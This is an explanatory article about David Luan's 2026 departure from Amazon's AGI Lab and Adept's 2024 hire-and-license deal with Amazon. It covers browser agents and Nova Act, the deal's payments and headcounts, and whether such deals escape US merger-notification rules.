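# David Luan's departure from Amazon's AGI Lab

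## Luan's announcement and the background to it

David Luan is an AI researcher and executive who ran Amazon's AGI Lab, a research group in San Francisco that built software to carry out tasks on websites. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Luan announced on LinkedIn that he would leave Amazon at the end of that week. He had joined 20 months earlier, when Amazon hired him and other staff of his startup, Adept, and licensed Adept's technology without buying the company. Five of Adept's co-founders, including Luan, moved to Amazon. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found from LinkedIn profiles that three of the other four had already left when Luan made his announcement. Amazon closed the lab's San Francisco site in July 2026.

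### The LinkedIn post

In his farewell post, Luan wrote that Amazon still had "incredible work to be done" and "opportunities for me to take on more areas". But with AGI "so close", he had decided to "spend 100% of my time on teaching AI systems brand new capabilities". By his account, he chose research over a larger role in Amazon's AI work. Amazon declined to comment to GeekWire beyond what Luan had written, so his post is the only public explanation from either side. People usually write such posts with former colleagues and future backers in mind, so its friendly tone is weak evidence about how the job had gone.

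Luan said he was leaving "to cook up something new" and had "a bet for what's next", but he did not reveal a new employer or company. Some weeks later, *5 Huge AWS Departures And Hires Of 2026* (2026), a list in the trade magazine CRN, still gave his new position as unknown. The list dates his departure from Amazon to March, but Luan's own timetable, which is better evidence, puts his last day at about Friday, February 27.

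Luan also described the lab's achievements, most of which concerned Nova Act, the AI model and developer toolkit that was its first major release. He said the lab had scaled up training methods from Adept and done new research in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is adjusted toward the attempts that score well. It had then offered the result to customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. He named the car rental company Hertz, the password manager 1Password, and Amazon.com itself. The first two show that outside companies had adopted the product, but not how heavily they used it.

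Luan, a self-described "childhood AWS fanboy", wrote that it had been incredible to "speedrun launching our own tier-1 AWS service", according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. Amazon unveiled Nova Act in March 2025 and made it generally available that December, less than three months before he resigned. Luan called Amazon "the underdog" in the field and said it was "quite satisfying" to see Nova Act at the top of REALBench, a public ranking of AI agents.

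Luan wrote that the team "will be in great hands with Peter DeSantis from here". DeSantis, a senior vice president with 27 years at Amazon, had taken charge of the company's large AI models, custom chips and quantum computing research two months earlier. Luan was therefore referring to an executive already responsible for the lab, not a new head of research. Bryan Silverthorn, a director of applied science who had also come from Adept, was still leading research on how to train agent models, GeekWire reported, and the co-founder Kelsey Szot was still on the team.

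Luan thanked Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy, AWS chief executive Matt Garman, DeSantis, and Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's AGI work when Luan arrived. "This wasn't an easy decision," he added.

### Luan's career

In the post, Luan presented his career as a series of early bets on ideas that others later took up. The available sources broadly support this account, although they contain little about his first jobs and conflict on some titles and dates.

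Early in his career, Luan was chief executive of Dextro, a deep learning company, and director of AI at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, according to CRN, which doesn't date either position. His entry in LittleSis, a public database of links between powerful people and organizations, also lists a fellowship from the Thiel Foundation, which the investor Peter Thiel created.

Luan then spent three years at OpenAI, leaving in 2020. He wrote in his post that he had been "lucky to incubate the first GPTs" there. The GPTs are OpenAI's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own, and they later became the basis of ChatGPT. The journalist Alex Heath wrote in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Luan for The Verge, that Luan helped drive the development of GPT-2, GPT-3 and the image generator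 DALL-E. LittleSis lists him as vice president of engineering and CRN as director of engineering, and he may have held both titles in turn. According to GeekWire, he ran research and engineering.

He went from OpenAI to Google, where he was a director in the research division for a little over a year and led the company's work on large language models. He left to co-found Adept and became its chief executive. GeekWire dates the founding to 2022 and LittleSis to 2021. The dates may differ because startups often exist for months before they are announced. The timeline below uses 2022. Adept set out to build AI that could use ordinary workplace software on an employee's behalf. By 2023 investors valued it at more than $1 billion.

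In his farewell, Luan claimed that Adept, which he helped found, "went all-in on agents before anyone else" and that its technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". "Computer use" means AI operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Former Adept staff did go to other AI companies, but "every major lab" is Luan's own estimate, and he gave no list to support it.

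Amazon hired Luan in June 2024. He first joined its "AGI autonomy team" under Prasad, according to an internal memo that Amazon gave Bloomberg for *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). The team's name probably explains his title. When Amazon announced the new San Francisco lab in December 2024, it called him "vice president of Autonomy" and head of the lab, and GeekWire gave the same title when he left. Other titles in the press, such as CRN's "Head of Artificial General Intelligence Lab and Agentic AI R&D", seem to describe his duties.

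### AGI, agents and hire-and-license deals

Luan's stated reason for leaving depends on the idea that AGI is near, but the term has no agreed threshold. In 2024, Bloomberg described it as advanced AI "that can think like a human". Reuters' *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group* (2026) used a stricter definition, a hypothetical system that surpasses human intelligence and can "learn, grow and operate autonomously". A person could believe that AI will soon meet the first definition without believing it will soon meet the second. Luan did not say in the quoted passages which he meant, so his "so close" is better read as a statement of conviction than as a checkable forecast.

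An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer. After a user gives it a goal, the agent examines the situation, takes an action and uses the result to choose the next one, until it determines that it has finished or cannot continue. For example, a chatbot can explain how to find a cheap flight to Denver, while an agent can search for flights, compare the fares and fill in the booking form.

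The loop also makes agents hard to build, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing a 20-step task is about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. Small gains in reliability therefore matter a great deal, as does the ability to notice a mistake and recover from it, because one error then need not ruin the task. Heath told podcast listeners that agents "really aren't all that reliable right now". In its founding announcement, Amazon listed agents that "self-course-correct" among the lab's first research goals, along with agents that learn from human feedback and work out what a user wants.

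A browser agent applies this loop to websites, reading the screen, clicking and typing as a person does. Programmers have long connected software to online services through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send structured requests to another. An API is usually faster and more dependable, but the owner of the service has to provide one, and many do not. A browser agent needs only the page that human visitors already see, but it has to cope with pop-ups, slow loading and layouts that change without notice. Nova Act is a browser agent that comes with tools for developers who want to automate work on websites.

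Before the launch of Nova Act, Luan told GeekWire that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence". That belief explains why the AGI Lab spent its first year on software that fills in web forms. When Amazon founded the lab, its initial focus was on agents that could act in the physical world as well as the digital one.

Luan came to Amazon through a hire-and-license deal, in which a large company hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology but does not buy the company. The press calls this an acqui-hire or a reverse acqui-hire. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer takes over the whole business, including its contracts, debts and intellectual property. Under a hire-and-license deal, the startup survives as a separate company, and Adept continued with its remaining employees. The structure has drawn the attention of the Federal Trade Commission, one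 of the two US agencies that enforce antitrust law, because it may let a large company absorb a startup without a formal merger review. It also leaves the large company exposed to departures like Luan's. The license does not lapse when an employee quits, but much of what Amazon wanted from Adept was the knowledge of people who were free to resign.

### The AGI organization and the AGI Lab

Amazon uses the letters AGI for two groups of very different size, and news coverage sometimes confuses them. The AGI organization is the whole division that builds the company's large AI models. Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025) described it as responsible for the Nova model family and the models behind the Alexa voice assistant. Despite its name, the organization mostly does commercial work on products that customers already use. Prasad led it until the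 end of 2025. His departure and the handover to DeSantis came on the same day, December 17, and Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) called the change a "leadership shakeup".

The AGI Lab was a small research group inside that organization. It started with the team from Adept, and in December 2024 Amazon was looking for "a few dozen" more people, including physicists, mathematicians and people from quantitative finance with no particular experience in AI. The plan was to stay small so that each researcher had as much computing power as possible. At its peak the lab had about 80 people, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cited. Luan announced the lab's formation with Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher and professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Abbeel had come to Amazon the same year through a similar deal with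 his startup, Covariant.

Luan ran the lab and Amazon's research on agents, but he never ran the company's AI efforts as a whole, although some headlines about his exit could leave that impression. Others in the organization built the main Nova models. In one week of July 2026, Amazon cut jobs in its AGI organization and confirmed that it was closing the San Francisco site. eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company was "eliminating some roles within parts of our AGI organization." The organization carried on, and Nova Act stayed on sale. Amazon told GeekWire that its research on frontier models, the most advanced ones, would continue under Abbeel.

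### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Luan and his co-founders start Adept. |
| June 2024 | Amazon hires Luan, four other co-founders and other Adept staff, and licenses Adept's technology. |
| December 2024 | Amazon founds the AGI Lab in San Francisco, with Luan as its head. |
| March 2025 | Amazon unveils Nova Act as a preview. |
| December 2025 | Nova Act becomes generally available on AWS. |
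| December 17, 2025 | Amazon puts the AGI organization under DeSantis and announces Prasad's departure. |
| February 24, 2026 | Luan announces that he will leave Amazon at the end of the week. |
| July 2026 | Amazon cuts jobs in the AGI organization and closes the San Francisco site. |

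## How Amazon took over Adept's team in 2024

### Adept's position in mid-2024

By the middle of 2024 Adept had raised about $414 million and still had no product on general sale. *A Human-Centric Path to AGI* (Motamedi, 2022) announced a first funding round of $65 million, co-led by the venture capital firms Greylock and Addition. General Catalyst and Spark Capital led a second round of $350 million in March 2023, according to Adept's *Announcing our Series B* (2023). Microsoft also invested, as did the venture arms of the software companies Workday and Atlassian. The second round reportedly valued Adept at about $1 billion.

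A recruiter using Adept's workplace assistant could tell it to find promising candidates on LinkedIn and copy their profiles into a Salesforce database, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Adept gave a demonstration in 2022 but then struggled to win major commercial customers, according to *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* (Garfinkle and Goldman, 2024). In late 2022, two co-founders, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, left to start Essential AI, which pursued a similar idea. Both had helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models.

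Adept gave a more cheerful account on its blog. The company described "happy beta customers" and said its product had automated workflows of up to dozens of steps in "mission-critical production environments", according to passages quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*. Both accounts could be accurate, since trials can go well without bringing in much revenue. Adept had planned to release a full product in 2024.

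Meanwhile, Adept's costs were rising. It trained its own large models, which can cost more than $100 million each. This cost more than the founders had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal story by Berber Jin and colleagues, reposted on a blog in Low's *Flailing AI Startups Seek Licensing Fee/Acqui-Hire Bailouts From Big Tech* (2024). In the spring of 2024, Luan and his team asked companies including Microsoft and Salesforce whether they would buy Adept, the Journal's sources said. Adept also talked to Meta, which decided against a deal, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024).

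The talks with Microsoft seem to have gone furthest. On June 18, two sources told Garfinkle and Goldman that Adept had signed a term sheet (an outline of a proposed deal) from Microsoft, and that the deal was not a standard acquisition. A Microsoft spokesperson answered that the company had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part". Siegler pointed out in *Behold* that this denial did not rule out hiring Adept's people. On June 28, Adept announced that its leaders were going to Amazon. The reports do not explain what happened to the Microsoft proposal.

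### Why Adept stopped building foundation models

Adept gave its reasons in a blog post on the day of the announcement. It had set out to build both "useful general intelligence" and an agent product for businesses. The company wrote that doing both "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". Foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, were the expensive part of the plan. Adept would therefore stop pursuing general intelligence and "focus entirely on solutions that enable agentic AI", using the models it already had.

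In *This is Big Tech's playbook for swallowing the AI industry*, Heath wrote that the post suggested Adept was running out of money. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information thought the deeper problem was sales, because it is hard to launch AI products without many customers when companies that already have customers are quickly adding advanced AI. These explanations fit together, since a startup with few customers has to keep raising money from investors to build its next model.

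TechCrunch's *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire* quoted an interview a year later in which Luan gave a more personal reason. He had not wanted to turn Adept into "an enterprise company that only sells small models". He wanted to work on what he called the four remaining research problems on the way to AGI, each of which would need a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Even a $10 billion cluster would have cost about 24 times all the money Adept had raised.

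In the blog post, Adept presented a business built on its existing models as a promising future for the staff who stayed. Luan's later remarks suggest that he had little interest in running such a business. He was defending a controversial deal at the time, but his remarks match the post on the main fact, that Adept could not pay for the research its founders wanted to do.

### The people and their new reporting lines

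The hiring is the best-documented part of the deal because Amazon gave GeekWire the full memo that Rohit Prasad, then head of its AGI organization, sent to staff. Prasad welcomed Luan and four other co-founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot, along with "a few other deeply talented team members". That wording understated the hiring, since Amazon hired most of Adept's workforce.

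Most of the people from Adept would report through Luan, whose "AGI Autonomy" team came under Prasad. A few product designers went instead to Amazon's devices and services division, under Mark Yoshitake. The memo also put Luan in charge of Amazon's existing Automations team, led by Shiv Vitaladevuni, which used foundation models to automate work in "virtual and physical environments".

Amazon kept most of the Adept group together under David Luan, Adept's former chief executive, and also assigned him some Amazon staff. The Adept group already knew how to work together, but the arrangement made much of Amazon's work on agents depend on one manager.

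The move was quick. By the time Reuters reported on the announcement, an Amazon spokesperson could say that the Adept employees had already joined.

### The license and the company left behind

Amazon also licensed Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models and "a few datasets". A multimodal model handles images as well as text, which an agent must do to read a screen. Prasad wrote that the license would "accelerate our roadmap for building digital agents that can automate software workflows". The lab's later product, Nova Act, grew out of this line of work.

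The license was non-exclusive, so Adept kept its technology and could still use it or license it to others, including Amazon's competitors. Without that freedom, the remaining company would have had nothing to sell, because it planned to run its product on the same models. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024), Michael Cusumano, a business professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called it "a new twist" to hire many of a startup's employees, license its technology and leave it "functioning but not really competing".

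Zach Brock, Adept's head of engineering, became chief executive of what remained, and Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product. The company would use and sell its existing technology but not create new AI models, according to the Journal. In his memo, Prasad described the company as independent, with "a product-focused mission".

Little is known about how Adept fared after the deal. *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*, a newsletter issue from February 2026, reported that Adept's website still loaded and its product still existed, but that its blog had "gone quiet". A live website is weak evidence of an active business, and the newsletter isn't a strong source. For example, it placed Adept's transformer inventors at Amazon, when Vaswani and Parmar had left for Essential AI long before the deal. No later report on Adept's staff, customers or revenue has surfaced, so its condition in late 2026 is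 unknown.

### How many people moved

Published headcounts for the deal seem to conflict:

| Source | Moved to Amazon | Stayed at Adept | Total before the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeekWire, from LinkedIn and Amazon | not given | about 20 | about 100 |
| Heath, from Amazon | close to 66% | not given | not given |
| Semafor | not given | about a third | not given |
| The Journal | some 50 | about 25 | about 75 (by addition) |

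The figure of 100 is probably the wrong one. It came from LinkedIn, where people list their own jobs and may be slow to update them after leaving. Adept declined to give a number. If 20 of 100 people had stayed, as many as 80% could have moved, which is the figure Heath first published. He then corrected it to "close to" 66%, attributing the new figure to Amazon spokesperson Alexandra Miller.

The figures mostly agree if Adept had about 75 employees. Fifty out of 75 is two thirds, which matches both Miller's percentage and the third of the staff that remained. Amazon's "about 20" would then be slightly below the Journal's 25. But if exactly 20 people stayed and they made up 34% of the company, Adept had only about 59 employees and 39 moved. The safest reading is that 40 to 50 people went to Amazon and 20 to 25 stayed.

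US senators Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren also cited the 66% figure in a July 2024 letter to antitrust officials (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024). They described it as "reportedly" true, in the same words Heath had used, and did not confirm it independently.

### Where the money went

Amazon declined to disclose the terms, so every public figure for the price comes from unnamed people who knew about the deal. When Adept made its announcement, Siegler asked whether any of the license fee would go to the startup's shareholders. About five weeks later, on August 2, Semafor's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (2024) reported that Adept would receive around $25 million and that its investors would "roughly recoup" the $414 million they had invested. The following week, the Journal put Amazon's license fee at about $330 million.

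These figures are inconsistent on their own. If Adept kept $25 million of the $330 million fee, $305 million was left for investors, about $109 million less than they had put in.

The Journal's story explains the difference. The fee was enough to repay investors "along with Adept's remaining cash", in the words that Low reposted. Adept had not spent everything it had raised, so investors got back some of their own unspent money as well as Amazon's. Neither report gives Adept's bank balance, but the other figures imply one:

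cash needed = $414 million + $25 million − $330 million = $109 million

The $109 million is only as accurate as the rounded figures behind it. If the $25 million came on top of the $330 million, Adept needed only $84 million of its own. If "roughly" meant that investors recovered 95% of their money, the $109 million falls to about $88 million. PYMNTS's *AI Firms Seek Big Tech Rescues as Enthusiasm Wanes* put the fee at $300 million, which would raise the $109 million to $139 million, but that article was summarizing the Journal's story, and the reposted text has $330 million.

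The estimate also helps show how close Adept was to running out of money. If the company had $109 million left, it had spent about $305 million in the 26 months since it announced its first round, or nearly $12 million a month, ignoring any revenue. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted about nine months. Alternatively, it could have paid for roughly one more large model, with almost nothing left for salaries. On these figures, Adept still had money but would soon have needed new investors to continue its original plan. That fits its explanation that fundraising would have taken up too much of its attention.

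The $25 million would have lasted longer in the smaller company. It came to $1 million for each of the 25 employees, enough for several years of ordinary salaries if computing costs stayed low. But a large new model cost at least four times as much, which helps explain why the remaining company gave up building them.

### Why the founders wanted investors repaid

According to Semafor, Adept's co-founders did not want their investors to lose money and arranged to repay them from the funds Amazon provided. Amazon did not pay the investors directly. Some of Semafor's sources said Luan oversaw the process. He did not respond to Semafor's requests for comment.

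Semafor's explanation was that people who may want to start another company cannot easily leave their venture capitalists "high and dry". Founders depend on a fairly small group of investors who talk to one another, and walking away from $414 million of their money would have made the next round much harder to raise. No founder has confirmed Semafor's explanation, but it fits Luan's stated plan, when he left Amazon, to start something new.

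Amazon may also have had a legal motive for paying Adept. Three months before the Adept deal, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection and paid a license fee of about $650 million. Garfinkle and Goldman reported that, according to a Microsoft spokesperson, the payment was needed to make Inflection's investors whole and to prevent lawsuits accusing the departing employees of taking trade secrets. Amazon has not given that reason for its own payment, but it faced a similar risk because it was hiring the people who had built Adept's technology to build the same kind of technology. A license made it much harder for anyone to claim that they had stolen it.

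### How the outcome compares with an ordinary purchase

In an ordinary acquisition, Amazon would have bought Adept's shares and the shareholders would have divided the price. Venture capital investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything. Adept's share terms are not public. If they were typical, a sale for about $414 million would have repaid investors in full and left almost nothing for anyone else.

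For Adept's investors, the deal resembled a purchase at a disappointing price. They had valued the company at $1 billion and received no profit. PYMNTS's *AI Firms’ Big Tech Deals Leave VC Investors in the Cold*, which summarized a Financial Times report on three such deals, described the venture firms as "essentially back where they started". Semafor's writer judged that the investors were unhappy, because venture funds need large gains to cover their many failures, but would not complain, because investors with a reputation for complaining lose future deals. Adept's ownership did not change, as it would have in a purchase, so the investors apparently still held shares in the smaller company.

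The founders gave up control of Adept and gained jobs at a company that could afford the research they wanted to do. Their pay at Amazon is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they did better than they would have in a sale. A sale would at least have been easier to present as a success. John Coyle, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told O'Brien and Parvini of the Associated Press that ordinary acqui-hires are often face-saving moves, because the founders of a struggling startup can say that they sold it to a famous company. Luan instead had to defend the structure of his deal. He called it "perfectly rational" for companies like Amazon to gather "critical mass on both talent and compute", and hoped to be remembered for research and not for deal structures.

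Some of Adept's other employees moved to Amazon, where most kept the same boss. The rest stayed at a startup that had lost most of its researchers and no longer aimed to build new models. If Amazon had bought Adept, they would all have had the same new owner, although buyers often lay people off. What happened to employees' shares and stock options is not public, but there was probably little cash left for them after investors took back roughly what they had put in.

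Amazon got most of what it would have gained from buying Adept, and got it faster. It hired the team and licensed the technology without taking on Adept's contracts, debts or remaining staff. Amazon could not stop Adept from licensing the same models to a competitor, but this mattered less because few people were left at Adept to improve them. Because Amazon did not buy the company, it also avoided notifying the government before the deal, though the FTC later sent it questions about the arrangement.

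### The case for taking the deal at face value

Many commentators treated the deal as an acquisition in disguise. Siegler proposed calling it a "hackquisition", and the senators wrote that Amazon had "effectively acquired the company". Semafor, however, argued that Amazon's description of the deal was plausible.

In this view, Adept's assets were its people, its business of selling to companies, and its AI models, and Amazon wanted only the people. Models go out of date quickly, and Amazon would need much larger ones than Adept had built to pursue AGI. Amazon said that the deal was not an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. It could have offered the best employees large bonuses to quit, as companies do every day. It paid the license fee as well because the founders would not abandon their backers. The writer added that stopping such deals would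 either discourage people from working where they want or make investors more cautious about funding startups, and that neither would help innovation.

Coyle partly agreed. He believed Amazon had clearly chosen the structure to avoid antitrust problems, but he rejected the term "reverse acqui-hire" and called the deal "a straight up poach". Companies hired away their competitors' teams long before the technology industry existed, and Coyle teaches students about a 1950s case involving a New York advertising agency.

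The strongest evidence for this argument is that Amazon left Adept's business with Brock and about 20 employees, who were free to sell the same technology to anyone. A buyer that wanted the business would not have left it behind. Adept was also looking for a way out before Amazon hired its team, so the deal didn't break up a company that was clearly going to succeed on its own.

Prasad told his staff that the license would speed up their work on agents, which suggests that Amazon wanted Adept's technology as well as its people. He may have been talking up the deal for an internal audience, but he named specific things that Amazon was licensing and what they would be used for.

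The size of the fee is also hard to explain as the price of a license. Amazon paid about $330 million for non-exclusive use of models that Semafor itself said were likely to become obsolete soon. Together with Adept's cash, the fee roughly equaled what it took to repay the investors and leave the remaining company some working money. The parties therefore seem to have based the fee on what the shareholders had invested, not on what the technology was worth to Amazon. Semafor's explanation that the payment was meant to repay the investors accounts for this. But paying a startup's shareholders in order to get its team is much of what a buyer does in an ordinary acqui-hire, even if the shares never change hands.

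## Whether deals like Adept's are mergers under antitrust law

Amazon paid roughly what Adept's investors had put in and hired most of the people who made the company valuable. If that amounted to a merger, the companies may have had to report the deal to the US government before closing it. The deal could also have been illegal if it reduced competition, whether or not they had to report it. Most of the public argument about Adept has been about the reporting requirement.

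### How premerger notification works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large acquisition to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then wait. This lets officials object before the companies combine, because separating them afterward is very hard.

The parties have to file only if the buyer is acquiring voting shares, assets or a controlling interest in an unincorporated business, and the deal is worth more than a threshold that the FTC adjusts every year. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2024) raised it to $119.5 million, effective March 6, 2024. For deals between $119.5 million and $478 million, the parties have to file only if one of them has at least $239 million in sales or assets and the other has at least $23.9 million. Above $478 million, the parties' size doesn't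 matter.

After filing, the parties must wait 30 days while officials review the deal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The US Federal Trade Commission Announces Revised HSR Filing Fees* (2024). Officials who are still concerned can send a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait. Companies that close a reportable deal without filing risk a fine.

If Amazon had bought all of Adept's shares for $330 million, the reported license fee, the price would have been about 2.8 times the 2024 threshold. Because that is below $478 million, the size of the parties would also have mattered. Amazon is far above the $239 million mark, and Adept would have passed the lower one if it held anything near the $109 million in cash that the reported figures imply. The companies would then have had to file and wait 30 days, and Amazon would have owed a $105,000 filing fee. A price of $414 million,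 enough to repay investors in full, would have had the same result.

Three senators who complained about the Amazon deal in July 2024 said it went ahead without a filing. The dates fit their account, since the deal was announced only ten days after the report of Adept's term sheet with Microsoft, which leaves little room for a 30-day wait.

### Why hiring and non-exclusive licenses fall outside the rules

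So far, officials have not read the HSR Act to treat hiring someone as an acquisition of shares or assets. CCIA, a technology trade group, argued in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) that labor can't be an asset because, under a provision of federal antitrust law, it is not "a commodity or article of commerce". Congress wrote that provision to protect labor unions, so it is a weak basis for a rule about corporate deals, but the FTC's practice is consistent with CCIA's conclusion.

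For example, a lawyer asked FTC (2006) staff about a company that planned to pay more than $100 million to win a customer from a competitor. The customer would use part of the money to end its contract with the competitor. The company would then offer jobs to the 18% to 25% of the competitor's workforce that had served the customer. The lawyer argued that the parties were creating an asset, not acquiring one, and did not have to report anything. The staff replied only "Agree." Amazon hired about two thirds of Adept's workforce, a much larger share, so the staff's reply supports Amazon's position only in part.

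The FTC office that runs the premerger notification program treats an exclusive license as an asset because the owner gives up the right to use its own technology, but it does not treat a non-exclusive license as one, whatever the price. In 1999, FTC staff agreed that a drug company could subtract the value of its non-exclusive patent licenses from a $15.12 million purchase, which brought the deal below the $15 million notification threshold at the time.

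FTC staff have also required little for a license to count as non-exclusive. Michael Verne of the FTC (2000) considered a university that had kept the right to use its own invention but had generally not used it. Verne wrote that keeping the right was enough to make the license non-exclusive, even if the university did not use it or intend to. In another letter, FTC staff accepted a license as non-exclusive even though the owner had promised not to license anyone else, because the owner could still use the technology itself.

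Adept's license easily passes these tests. On this reading, Amazon acquired nothing that counted toward the $119.5 million, no matter how much it paid. But the letters are informal advice, and the FTC warns that they do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

### The rule against avoidance

The main argument against Amazon relies on a federal regulation, 16 CFR 801.90. Under this rule, if companies use a "device" to avoid the HSR Act, officials disregard the device and apply the act to "the substance of the transaction". Critics say hire-and-license deals are such a device. In March 2026, the FTC's top antitrust official said these deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

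The government has rarely enforced the rule. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the main cases. In the late 1980s, some investors wanted to buy into public companies without alerting them, so they had investment banks buy some of the shares under agreements that let the investors take the shares over later. The government said the banks were merely the investors' agents. One investor, Donald Trump, agreed to pay a $750,000 penalty. Beazer, a British construction company, similarly used a partnership with two financial institutions to buy shares in Koppers, an American company, and paid a $760,000 penalty in 1992.

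The most recent of these settlements involved Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016. Toshiba, which was in financial trouble, needed the money before its fiscal year ended on March 31, too soon for a merger review. It put the voting shares in a shell company for a nominal sum and sold Canon options on nearly all the ordinary shares for $6.1 billion. Canon filed for merger review later and exercised the options in December, after officials had cleared the purchase. The government argued that Canon had really owned the business since March, because only Canon stood to gain or lose from its performance. In 2019, Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million.

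FTC staff then explained that they apply the rule by asking whether the benefit that motivated a deal's structure came from "avoiding or delaying filing". Toshiba's wish for quick money was legitimate, but the structure provided the money quickly only by delaying the filing, which made it an avoidance device. A structure chosen for a tax saving unrelated to the filing would have been acceptable, even if it also let the companies avoid filing.

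### How the rule applies to Adept

HSF Kramer listed warning signs from the past cases and argued that hire-and-license deals show none of them. The firm advises companies on mergers, so it has reason to prefer a narrow rule, but most of those signs are indeed a poor match for the public facts about Adept.

| Warning sign in past cases | The Adept deal |
|---|---|
| Someone holds shares on the buyer's behalf | No sign of this |
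| Ownership moves to the buyer after clearance | No; Adept's ownership apparently did not change |
| The buyer takes on the target's gains and losses before filing | No; Adept's remaining business stayed with its shareholders |
| The buyer pays nearly everything before clearance | Amazon paid without any review, but for a license and not for shares |
| The steps would need a filing if combined into one | Disputed |

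The staff's question about motive is more dangerous for Amazon. If Amazon did not want Adept's business, as it has said, the structure had a benefit unrelated to filing. But Amazon also got its new team within days. If it chose the structure for speed, or to keep officials from examining the deal, the benefit came directly from not filing, as Toshiba's did. Internal documents would help show which motive mattered more, but none have become public.

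Even after proving a bad motive and setting the device aside, officials would have to show that Amazon had in substance acquired shares or assets worth more than $119.5 million. Their best evidence would be the size of the fee. They could also argue that the license was exclusive in practice, as Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal did in March 2026 about the chipmaker Nvidia, which had licensed technology from the startup Groq and hired its key engineers. The senators wrote that other companies would pay less for Groq's technology once the people who could improve it had left.

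HSF Kramer conceded that a license could be exclusive in fact if the licensor dissolved after granting it. Adept did not dissolve, and under the staff's 2000 letter, its right to use its own technology would keep the license from being exclusive even if Adept never used it. Amazon therefore has the stronger position under existing guidance. To win, the government would have to apply the rule more broadly than it did in any of these cases.

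Amazon has not publicly made this argument about Adept. Its spokespeople declined to comment when reporters asked about the FTC's questions, and no fuller reply has surfaced.

### What officials did about Adept and similar deals

On July 11, 2024, less than two weeks after Adept's announcement, Senators Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren asked the FTC to investigate the deal (U.S. Senate, 2024). The agency was already examining whether Microsoft had structured its Inflection deal to avoid a merger review, and the senators wanted the same treatment for Amazon. They were also concerned about competition, because Amazon was absorbing Adept's team after investing $4 billion in Anthropic, which was competing with Adept to build large general-purpose models.

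Five days later, Reuters' *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* reported that the FTC had asked Amazon for more information about the deal. The inquiry was informal and need not lead to an official investigation. CNBC confirmed the inquiry through its own source.

In 2026 the senators wrote that their letter had prompted the inquiry. The order of events is consistent with that, but neither news report credited the letter, and Reuters linked the request to the FTC's growing concern about how companies were structuring AI deals. The agency had been studying partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies since January 2024, so it might well have questioned Amazon without the letter.

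The FTC has never announced a result of its informal inquiry into the Adept deal. CCIA wrote in May 2026 that the FTC and the Justice Department had not brought an enforcement action against any deal of this kind, and no later action over Adept had become public by early December 2026. Officials can drop an informal inquiry without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean that they approved the deal, and they may never have reached a decision.

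In May 2025 the Justice Department was investigating whether Google had structured its agreement with the chatbot maker Character.AI to avoid review, according to *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025). No outcome has surfaced from that investigation either.

Amazon faced a second complaint, over its hiring of three founders and a quarter of the staff of the robotics startup Covariant. A whistleblower told regulators that this was an illegal, disguised acquisition, according to Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025), which summarized a Washington Post story. A second summary, Fabbri's *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon’s AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws*, put the deal at $380 million and reported that the FTC was reviewing the complaint and that Amazon defended the structure as legal. The whistleblower also alleged that the terms limited Covariant's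 freedom to sell its technology to others. Under the staff's advice, the license might still not have been exclusive if Covariant could use the technology itself.

According to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in a television interview on January 16, 2026, that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure they were not a way around merger review. The agency had questioned Amazon about the Adept deal 18 months earlier, so the word "beginning" suggests that the inquiry had not settled its policy. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) reports that Ferguson ruled out a "one-size-fits-all rule" but said the FTC might issue new guidance.

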